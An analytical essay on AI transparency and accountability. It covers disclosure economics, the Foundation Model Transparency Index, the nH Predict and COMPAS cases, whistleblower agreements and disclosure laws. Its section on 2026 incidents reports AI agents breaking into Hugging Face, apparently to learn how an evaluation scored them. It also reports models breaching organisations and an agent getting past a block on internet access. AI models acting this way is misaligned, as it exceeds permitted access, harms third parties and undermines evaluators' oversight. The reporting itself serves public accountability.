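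*Seeing without knowing* (2018), by the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that seeing inside a system is not the same as being able to govern it. Even if a bank published its whole model, a loan applicant might discover that her neighbourhood counted against her and still have no one to appeal to. The model may also have changed by the time anyone has studied it. The paper also argues that publishing too much material can hide the important parts.

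Their argument is a good reason to go beyond transparency. It does little to justify withholding information, because an appeals body that could overturn the bank's decision would still need to know how the bank made it.

### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies will reveal the truth even if no law requires them to. They considered sellers who know more about their products than buyers do, and who can either prove how good a product is or say nothing. Buyers know that a seller with good news would want to share it, so they treat silence as a bad sign.

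Suppose five AI developers have safety ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the best. Each knows its own rating and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the five ratings but not which developer has which, so they assume that a silent developer has the average rating of all the silent ones.

| Ratings of the silent developers | What customers assume about each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
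| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | No one |

At first, customers assume that every developer is a 3, so the two best ones disclose their ratings. The remaining developers average 2, so the one rated 3 now has a reason to disclose. The developer rated 2 then does the same. The worst developer never discloses, but customers know its rating because it is the only one left.

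A company's silence about its safety tests would imply bad results only under several conditions that AI developers often don't meet. If developers did meet these conditions, governments would have little reason to require disclosure.

### Why AI developers can stay silent

Customers have to be able to verify what a company discloses. If developers could claim a high score without proof, they all would, and customers would learn nothing from the claim. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied, 12 published capability test results for their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

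Customers also have to know that the company has the information. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models' risks before release and published the results at the time. The other nine may have skipped such tests, withheld the results or published them late.

This uncertainty protects companies with bad results. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each rating from 1 to 5. One developer in each pair has run the tests and the other hasn't, but outsiders don't know which. The tested developers rated 3, 4 and 5 disclose their ratings. The seven that stay silent are the five untested developers, whose true ratings average 3, and the tested developers rated 1 and 2. The seven average about 2.6, so the two with bad results look better than they are. A tested developer rated 3 still does better by disclosing, so only those two withhold their results.

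Disclosure can also be expensive. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability results help sell a model, while evidence of risk could help people sue if the model harms them. They also think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case.

In the example with five developers, suppose that disclosing hurts a company as much as losing 1.2 points of its rating, perhaps because of lawsuits. The developers rated 5 and 4 would still disclose. The developer rated 3 would not, because disclosing would leave it with the equivalent of 1.8, while customers assume that a silent company is rated 2. The three worst developers would all stay silent and look the same. The worst would gain the most, and the developer rated 3 would look worse than it was,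 even if it had done nothing wrong.

The argument also assumes that customers notice silence and distrust it. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough when others withheld information. Real customers may never have seen a system card, so they wouldn't notice a missing section. AI safety also has no single measure that everyone accepts, so a developer that does badly on one kind of risk can publish its results on another.

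Some companies disclose much more than others, possibly because their customers ask for more. Wan and colleagues found that developers selling mainly to businesses were the most transparent, and suggest that a business takes on some of a model's risks when it builds a product with it. Companies with both consumer apps and business customers scored less than half as high on average. But Amazon, which the researchers counted as selling to businesses, scored far below IBM. They counted Anthropic as a mixed company because it has a consumer app, though most of its revenue comes from businesses.

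### What the Transparency Index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to measure what developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company out of 100, with one point for each piece of information it adequately discloses about its main model. In the 2025 edition, 34 points cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems.

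The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to report on themselves, and the researchers wrote reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for material they had missed. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They discussed their disagreements, then showed every company its scores. The companies' corrections and additional disclosures raised the scores by about ten points on average.

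The 13 companies scored 40.69 on average, compared with 58 in the 2024 edition and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed the least about what went into their models, averaging about nine of 34 points. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed.

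Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, were in the middle.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Microsoft, the Forum's other member at the time, declined to take part. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI scored the same on 85 of the 100 indicators, but this could be because they have similar products, rivals and legal worries.

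The five companies' average was 38 in 2023, about 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025. The 2025 score isn't comparable with the earlier ones, so the drop doesn't show that the companies returned to their old level of secrecy. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. The researchers also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now has to list those it specifically trained the model to have.

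The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions lost only five or six points on average, compared with 17 overall, according to the changes in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Their average combines a gain of 31 points for IBM with losses of 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral.

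Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal things that no outsider would have found. All nine did so in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so some of Mistral's large fall may reflect less effort spent on the index. Of the companies that the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024. One that refused said that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

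The best evidence that some companies became more secretive is that they stopped publishing information they used to publish. OpenAI no longer discloses its cloud supplier, and AI21 Labs no longer discloses the size of its training data or the energy it used for training. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These are only a few examples, but they don't depend on how the researchers rewrote the indicators.

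Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the transparency index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe. The researchers can't look inside a company to check what it tells them, and every indicator counts equally. A developer could gain a point by publishing its organisation chart while still withholding the results of its risk tests.

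The index is also getting old. In October 2026, Exame still described the 2025 edition as the latest, and that edition covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4. It therefore doesn't show how much developers have disclosed about the much more capable models of 2026, or whether new disclosure laws have made a difference.

### When secrecy is justified

Some information would do more harm than good if it were public. A developer that published exactly how it protects its model weights might help someone steal them. A list of the websites it used for training could help an attacker plant misleading text in the next model's training data. Google gave this as a reason for not disclosing some of its data sources.

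Security concerns don't justify withholding all information about security measures, however. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described their measures against model theft in enough detail to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which both cited security as a reason not to disclose other information. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail weakens protection little, if at all.

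The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy when the information is itself dangerous. If testers find a series of questions that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, publishing the questions would help anyone who wanted the answer. But the developer can still disclose that its safeguards failed, how often they failed and whether it has fixed them, and it can give the questions to a government laboratory. Once the developer has repaired the flaw in every version that people use, it has much less reason to hide what the flaw was.

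Disclosing an algorithm could also help people cheat it. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues have argued that publishing the code of a system that selects tax returns for audit could help tax cheats avoid audits. Rudin replies that a well-designed system is hard to cheat in a harmful way. Someone who "games" a credit score by paying off debts has become a better borrower, as the lender wanted. This argument applies to credit scores but not to a chatbot's safeguards, which people may study to find a way around them.

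Nobody should publish people's conversations with a chatbot to show how they use it, but privacy gives companies less reason to withhold statistics, such as those Anthropic published from an analysis of a million conversations. Wan and colleagues consider Anthropic a leader in this kind of transparency, though no company, including Anthropic, published detailed figures on how much people used its main model.

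Among the reasons for secrecy, competitors care most about trade secrets. If rivals could copy an expensive discovery for free, companies would have less reason to pay for the research. Google also fears that competitors could work out its methods by combining facts that are harmless separately, such as the amount of computing it used, the model's size and design, and a summary of its training data. This is plausible, and a reader who sees only one of the withheld facts might underestimate the danger of disclosing it.

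IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM estimated $10 million for one of its Granite models, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer gave a figure of $7 million to $8 million. Neither company seems to have expected disclosure to ruin its business, but this is weak evidence about frontier developers, whose rivals would learn much more valuable information from their figures.

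Secrecy about progress may also make a race between developers safer, though in race models this happens mainly when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. Even then, it does not justify hiding safety problems, because a rival that learns about a dangerous flaw can check its own systems for it.

None of these reasons applies to every fact or every audience. A company can often publish a summary, delay publication until the danger has passed, or share the details confidentially. Its reasons for secrecy should therefore be specific enough for others to judge. Google said which harm it feared from disclosing particular kinds of information. Anthropic left 27 of the 100 indicators undisclosed and gave one reason for all of them, "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Some of those 27 facts may well be worth protecting, but readers can't tell which.

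## When hidden information leaves no one answerable

A company's secrets do the most harm when someone needs them to hold the company to account. People often use "accountable" as loose praise for any organisation that seems open or well run, which doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular company is accountable. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, proposed a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He was writing about the European Union, but his definition suits companies just as well.

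### Who answers to whom

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Publishing a system card does not by itself make a developer accountable, because the card is addressed to nobody in particular and readers can't make the developer answer their questions. Bovens therefore treats transparency as something that helps a forum hold an actor to account, not as a form of accountability. Consulting the public before a decision isn't accountability either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

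Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, because an actor that risks nothing is only volunteering information. Other scholars think reporting and debate are enough. The consequences need not be legal, and the forum need not impose them itself. A minister may have to resign, or an official may lose their reputation. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still get a victim compensated, and an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it.

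An actor may also answer to one body but not to another. Anthropic must answer to the SEC if its share filing misleads investors, but that duty gives a hospital no right to an explanation when criminals use Claude to attack it. An accountability gap exists when no outside body can both obtain an explanation for a particular harm or risk and impose consequences.

### Five conditions

Bovens's definition assumes that the forum already knows whom to question and about what. Hidden information can prevent both, so outsiders must first learn that something happened and be able to trace it to someone. The definition implies three more conditions. The forum needs a standard to judge by and the power to compel answers from an unwilling actor, and it or another body must be able to impose consequences. The political scientist Johan Olsen's list, quoted in *Introduction*, an academic book chapter on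 accountability, also includes establishing the facts and assigning responsibility.

Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent from a software firm manage its appointments. The agent deletes some of them, and a patient misses a cancer scan. If the clinic never notices the deletion, everyone will think the patient forgot. If it notices but can't tell which of its three software suppliers caused the problem, each can blame the other two. If it knows which supplier was at fault but no law or contract sets a standard of care, the supplier can admit fault without owing anything.

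Even with a clear standard, the clinic may need test results showing that the supplier knew about the fault, and the supplier has no reason to hand them over unless someone can force it to. The clinic may also win its case but find that its contract limits compensation to one month's fee of $200, which would give the supplier little reason to change anything.

In each version only one condition fails, yet the supplier is not held to account. Improving one condition therefore does less than people might expect. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 33%. Making one of them certain would raise this to 41%. In practice the conditions are not independent, since a company that can hide an accident can probably hide its cause too. But more disclosure still achieves little where no standard exists or no one can impose a penalty.

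A forum can sometimes find a substitute for a missing condition. A journalist can't compel a company to answer, but a leaked document may contain the same information, and the company may lose customers if the journalist publishes it.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

Sometimes everyone has the facts and still can't find anyone to blame. Matthias argues in the 2004 philosophy paper *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn make such cases common. We can justly hold someone responsible only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle he used normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

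Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so neither the maker nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Nobody had enough control to bear the responsibility, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

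An accountability gap is different because it depends on whether anyone can get an explanation and impose consequences. Either gap can occur without the other.

| | An outside body can get an explanation and impose consequences | No outside body can |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone could have prevented the harm** | A court makes a lift company pay for a fault it knew about | The company hides the fault and blames the users |
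| **Nobody could have foreseen or controlled it** | Inspectors study the lift's records and order a limit on waiting times | The owner keeps the records secret, so nobody learns why the lift failed |

The responsibility gap may be narrower than Matthias suggests. He accepts that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without warning buyers of the dangers. AI developers can often give that kind of warning. Suppose tests show that an agent exceeds its instructions once in every 1,000 tasks, and customers give it a million tasks a day. The developer can't predict which tasks will go wrong, but it should expect about 1,000 failures a day. The law can also make someone pay for harm without proof of fault, as it does in many countries for people who keep dangerous animals. Matthias doubts that this would be just for the makers of learning machines, but the people injured by those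 machines have even less control over them than the makers do.

A company can also claim a responsibility gap where none exists. It may be true that nobody could have known about a problem, but often only the company's own test results and messages can show whether somebody did. If outsiders can't obtain those records, they can't tell a hidden mistake from bad luck.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

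Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover older people. In spring 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin with such a plan from UnitedHealthcare, fractured his leg and ankle. The company covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued UnitedHealth. They allege that it denied people coverage they had paid for by using nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with about six million earlier patients.

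Patients knew when their own coverage ended, but had little way of knowing what part a program had played or how many others were in the same position. The public learned about nH Predict mainly from the news site STAT, which began reporting on it in March 2023. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, an essay by the Oxford law professor Cofone, cites STAT's finding that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's predictions. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, though staff would have had more freedom with individual patients if the target applied to an average.

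That target makes it hard to trace a decision to anyone. The company calls nH Predict a care-support tool that helps guide recovery planning, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Insurers told Senate investigators that a human had to make every final denial. But if a doctor signs the denial and her employer expects her to agree with the program, the signature doesn't show who decided. The court has not yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

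The standard is also narrow. Federal law overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, and the judge let them continue only with claims that UnitedHealth broke its own contracts. The company's documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The case therefore depends on whether they made the decisions, regardless of how accurate the program's predictions were. UnitedHealth would not have broken this promise if doctors had freely consulted a bad program.

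On 9 March 2026, in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to answer many of the plaintiffs' questions. The company had to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers hoped to gain and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgement. It also had to hand over records from its AI review board, evaluations and pay records of the staff who recommended care, and any projections of savings from buying naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. The order covered the period from January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs could compare its practices before and after.

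The judge refused requests for the program's source code, data and rules, UnitedHealth's overall profits, and its internal investigations into other algorithms. The company had to identify the staff who helped end coverage for 300 patients, not all of them, because it said there were thousands. It originally had 21 days to comply, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) later gave it longer. The documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, so the public may not see them.

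The court has not yet imposed any cost on UnitedHealth in the case. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of other patients, and sets an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether the company could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

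Patients can appeal to get their own care covered, but this does little to discipline an insurer. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed UnitedHealth's denials, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. If an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 stays worth $10,000 each, and two patients appeal and win, it pays $20,000 that it already owed and keeps $9.98 million.

The lawsuit uses the first of these figures to claim a "90% error rate", which social media posts have repeated. But the figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't measure how often the program was wrong. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, and nobody would review the other 9,980. If only patients with strong cases appealed, the true error rate could be far lower, but if most of the others were too ill or discouraged to appeal, it could be just as high.

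Government investigators have better data, though not about nH Predict itself. In June 2026 the health department's inspector general published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), which covered requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, as patients need to do after some hospital stays. The AHA, which represents hospitals, reports that naviHealth processed half of these requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% at plans that made the decision themselves. Plans overturned 97% of its appealed denials. This suggests that naviHealth often refused care that patients were entitled to, but the data covers admission to a facility, while the lawsuit concerns how long patients could stay.

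The claim that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate more than doubled needs similar care. It comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The magistrate judge and Cofone both connect the increase to nH Predict. But in a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the subcommittee (2026) described it as an increase in denials for skilled nursing facilities in the two years after the company's parent bought naviHealth. UnitedHealthcare had started using nH Predict before the purchase, and a new owner could have raised denials in many ways.

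The two senators also complained that little had changed since their report. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. The difference is too small to show that the denial rate got worse, but it clearly didn't improve, even though the investigators had obtained more than 280,000 pages of insurers' documents. The senators asked the company to send new figures by 28 July, along with its current policy on letting AI make final denials, but their letter did not have the force of a subpoena.

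### A secret formula in a criminal sentence

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth eventually found a court that would compel answers, but Eric Loomis did not. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged him in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing them with similar offenders. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

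Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the way it weighed each factor as a trade secret. Eric Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information, as the constitution requires. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and could argue that the scores were wrong. The court also relied on the trial judge's explanation that other factors supported the sentence and that he would have imposed the same one without the scores.

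This reasoning lets a defendant correct the facts that go into the program but not how it uses them. If Northpointe had counted an arrest at 16 as twice as serious as one at 30, Loomis could have confirmed his age at each arrest without learning that. He knew that the program had rated him and which company had made it, and he had a constitutional standard to invoke. But he couldn't compel an explanation, and Northpointe, which was not a party to the case, faced no penalty whatever the program's flaws.

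Northpointe asked to file a brief, and the court refused. One justice objected in a separate opinion, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, arguing that judges facing complicated research should be more willing to accept such help. The company would have chosen what to explain, but the justices might have learned more about the program they were ruling on.

The formula might not have helped Loomis much anyway. He needed to know whether people with his scores reoffended as often as the scores implied, which a list of weights doesn't show. Wisconsin could have checked by following released offenders, but it had not yet completed such a study. Studies elsewhere had mixed results. A New York study found the general reoffending score satisfactory. A 2010 California study found the same for general reoffending but not for violence. ProPublica reported that in a Florida county COMPAS was more likely to wrongly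 rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants, but Northpointe disputed this.

The court responded by requiring reports that include COMPAS scores to carry warnings that the company keeps the method secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin and that some studies suggest racial bias. Judges may not treat a score as the deciding factor. These limits are sensible, but judges who are warned that a score may be wrong still don't know how far to discount it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

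### Three dates for every incident

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly accessed computer systems without permission. To judge how a company handled such an incident, outsiders need to know when it happened, when the company found out and when it told anyone else. The time between the incident and its discovery shows how well the company monitors its models, and the time between discovery and disclosure shows how long it kept quiet.

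The dates below come from OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face break-in, Anadolu Agency's account of Anthropic's disclosure, and September reports by the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. Where the table gives a latest possible date for when the company knew, it is the disclosure date, because the company must have known by then.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders learned |
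|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during misconfigured evaluations | From April | 30 July at the latest | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | 25 September at the latest | By 25 September |
| An OpenAI agent in training gets past a block on internet access | 20 September | 25 September at the latest | By 25 September |

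The first of Anthropic's breaches became public about three months or more after it happened. If Anthropic discovered it in late July, the company told the public promptly, but its monitoring had failed for months. If Anthropic discovered it in April, its monitoring worked, but the company kept quiet. The public can't tell which of these very different failures occurred from the dates of the breach and its disclosure alone. Companies that disclose an incident should therefore say when they discovered it, preferably with evidence.

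The Hugging Face case went better, largely because the victim was another company, which noticed the break-in and had its own reasons to disclose it. Hugging Face told the public four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and the research group Redwood published their own reports alongside OpenAI's. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how an evaluation scored them. These findings are more credible than OpenAI's account alone, although the investigators presumably depended on OpenAI for the agents' records and could not have forced it to supply them.

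Bodies with that kind of power got involved later. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the break-in. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, told Reuters that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies.

Hugging Face would have known about the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing. When a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, there may be no outside victim, and only the developer's staff may be able to tell the public.

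### What departing staff could say

Until 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to stay silent. In May of that year, the news site Vox reported that the company's exit agreement barred them from ever criticising it or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned, which often made up most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He told the New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million and that he had been prepared to lose it.

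The secrecy of OpenAI's agreement mattered as much as its ban on criticism. If dozens of people leave a company and none complains, outsiders might reasonably conclude that there was little to complain about, unless they know that complaining would cost each person a fortune. The agreement stopped former staff from warning outsiders that their silence meant little.

Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents granting similar powers, though an executive may sign a document without reading every clause. Later that month OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticise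 them.

This did not settle every complaint. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to do so. The same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had banned criticism, though it had not tied the ban to vested equity. It said it would not enforce the ban.

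Former employees can now say that they think a company is reckless, but they still owe it confidentiality, so they often can't publish the test result that made them think so. A warning without documents gives outsiders a reason to investigate, but someone else still has to compel the company to answer, or a law has to protect the employee who reports what they saw.

### Is opacity usually a choice?

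Cofone argues that opacity usually comes from a decision to withhold information, not from the complexity of the technology. An organisation can't always say why a program reached a particular result, but it can report how many people the program affected, how often it was wrong and how it was tested.

He is probably right about nH Predict. UnitedHealth could have reported how many patients appealed and how many won without revealing any code, and regulators would have seen the problem years earlier. The evidence from COMPAS is more mixed. Northpointe chose to keep its formula secret, but there was no Wisconsin validation study to disclose because nobody had finished one. In such cases someone has to produce the information, and Wisconsin, which used the scores, was as well placed to do that as Northpointe.

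The incidents of 2026 show another limit to the argument. A company that discovers a breach three months late did not choose to conceal it during those months, although it did choose how much to spend on monitoring. Late detection therefore calls for a different remedy from concealment.

The word "usually" also needs more support than one lawsuit can give. Lawyers and journalists pursue cases where they expect to find records, so famous cases are disproportionately ones where a company had the answer and withheld it. Cofone also says that UnitedHealth resisted disclosure because it would have revealed what the system was doing. That may be true, but companies also resist broad requests because they are expensive, and the magistrate judge agreed with UnitedHealth that several requests went too far. She did not order the company to hand over the source code because it wasn't relevant to the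 contract claims, but a judge might decide differently in a lawsuit about whether the predictions were accurate.

Defenders of the present system can reply that outsiders did get answers. STAT found the 1% target, Senate investigators read the insurers' internal emails, a court ordered UnitedHealth to open its files, and Vox published OpenAI's exit terms. None of this required a new AI law, and companies that know they could be exposed may behave better.

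The answers came slowly, however. Lokken lost his coverage in 2022, the order to produce documents came nearly four years later, and a trial is unlikely before the end of 2027. A late penalty can still deter misconduct if it is large enough to make up for the cases that never come out. If hiding a problem earns a company $10 million and the chance of exposure is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $40 million, which is far more than the cost of restoring one patient's coverage.

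The successes also don't show how often outsiders fail, because undiscovered secrets never appear on the list. Investigators can get around this by checking cases that nobody has complained about. The inspector general has already examined individual claims that large Medicare Advantage insurers refused, and found that the insurers had denied care that traditional Medicare would have covered. With patients' records, and without the source code, investigators could estimate how often UnitedHealth ended coverage too soon by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the patients whose length of stay nH Predict had estimated.

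## Disclosure laws and audits, and who controls them

Investigators can check cases that nobody has complained about only if someone can make the company hand over its records. The European Union and several American states now require frontier developers to disclose some of their records. The company usually writes these disclosures itself, so their value depends on whether anyone independent can check them.

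### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply only to those whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at large developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

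| | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of training data; technical documents; for the most powerful models, risk assessments and serious incidents | The public gets the training summary; the EU's AI Office gets the rest, some of it only on request | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models itself | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
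| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; a report on each new model; critical safety incidents; risks from the company's own use of its models | The public gets the framework and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | No routine inspector; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework; safety incidents, within 72 hours | The public gets the framework; a new office in the Department of Financial Services gets the incidents | The new office; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

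Illinois has also passed SB 315, a law on frontier developers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to California's.

The American fines are small for the companies they target. Anthropic took in $1 million about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A 3% EU fine on Anthropic's 2025 revenue would come to about $138 million.

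SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks when they report dangers to their managers, the Attorney General or federal authorities. They can sue if the company punishes them. This protection doesn't cover employees who go to a newspaper, contractors, or people who have already left the company, such as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

### What the public may not learn

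SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

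If an incident qualifies, the company has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The office keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. If a summary lists six reported incidents, readers won't know whether six companies had one each or one company had all six, so it won't help customers choose between developers.

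Confidentiality can still be useful. American pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to a NASA programme since the 1970s, and many would probably say less if their names were attached. But when a plane crashes, public investigators examine the accident separately and publish their findings. SB 53 provides for no equivalent investigation, so it relies mostly on confidential reporting.

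Developers may also black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The rule is sensible if an official sometimes compares the two versions. Otherwise, a company could give one vague reason for everything it removed, as Anthropic did for 27 items in the Transparency Index.

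Some companies object to disclosure altogether. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI might be right that some details of its data are valuable to competitors, but even a lawsuit that fails can delay disclosure.

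A more basic problem is that SB 53 lets each company write the safety framework it then has to follow. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if its model passes a particular hacking test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models pass and both companies carry on, only the first has broken its framework, so the law punishes the company that made the clearer promise. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

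Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also write their own frameworks, but they send these to the AI Office, which can object. The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to deal with the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. In New York, the new office will report publicly each year, so what the public learns will depend on how much detail its staff include.

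### Enforcement up to December 2026

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, but it did not cover the incident that caused widespread alarm.

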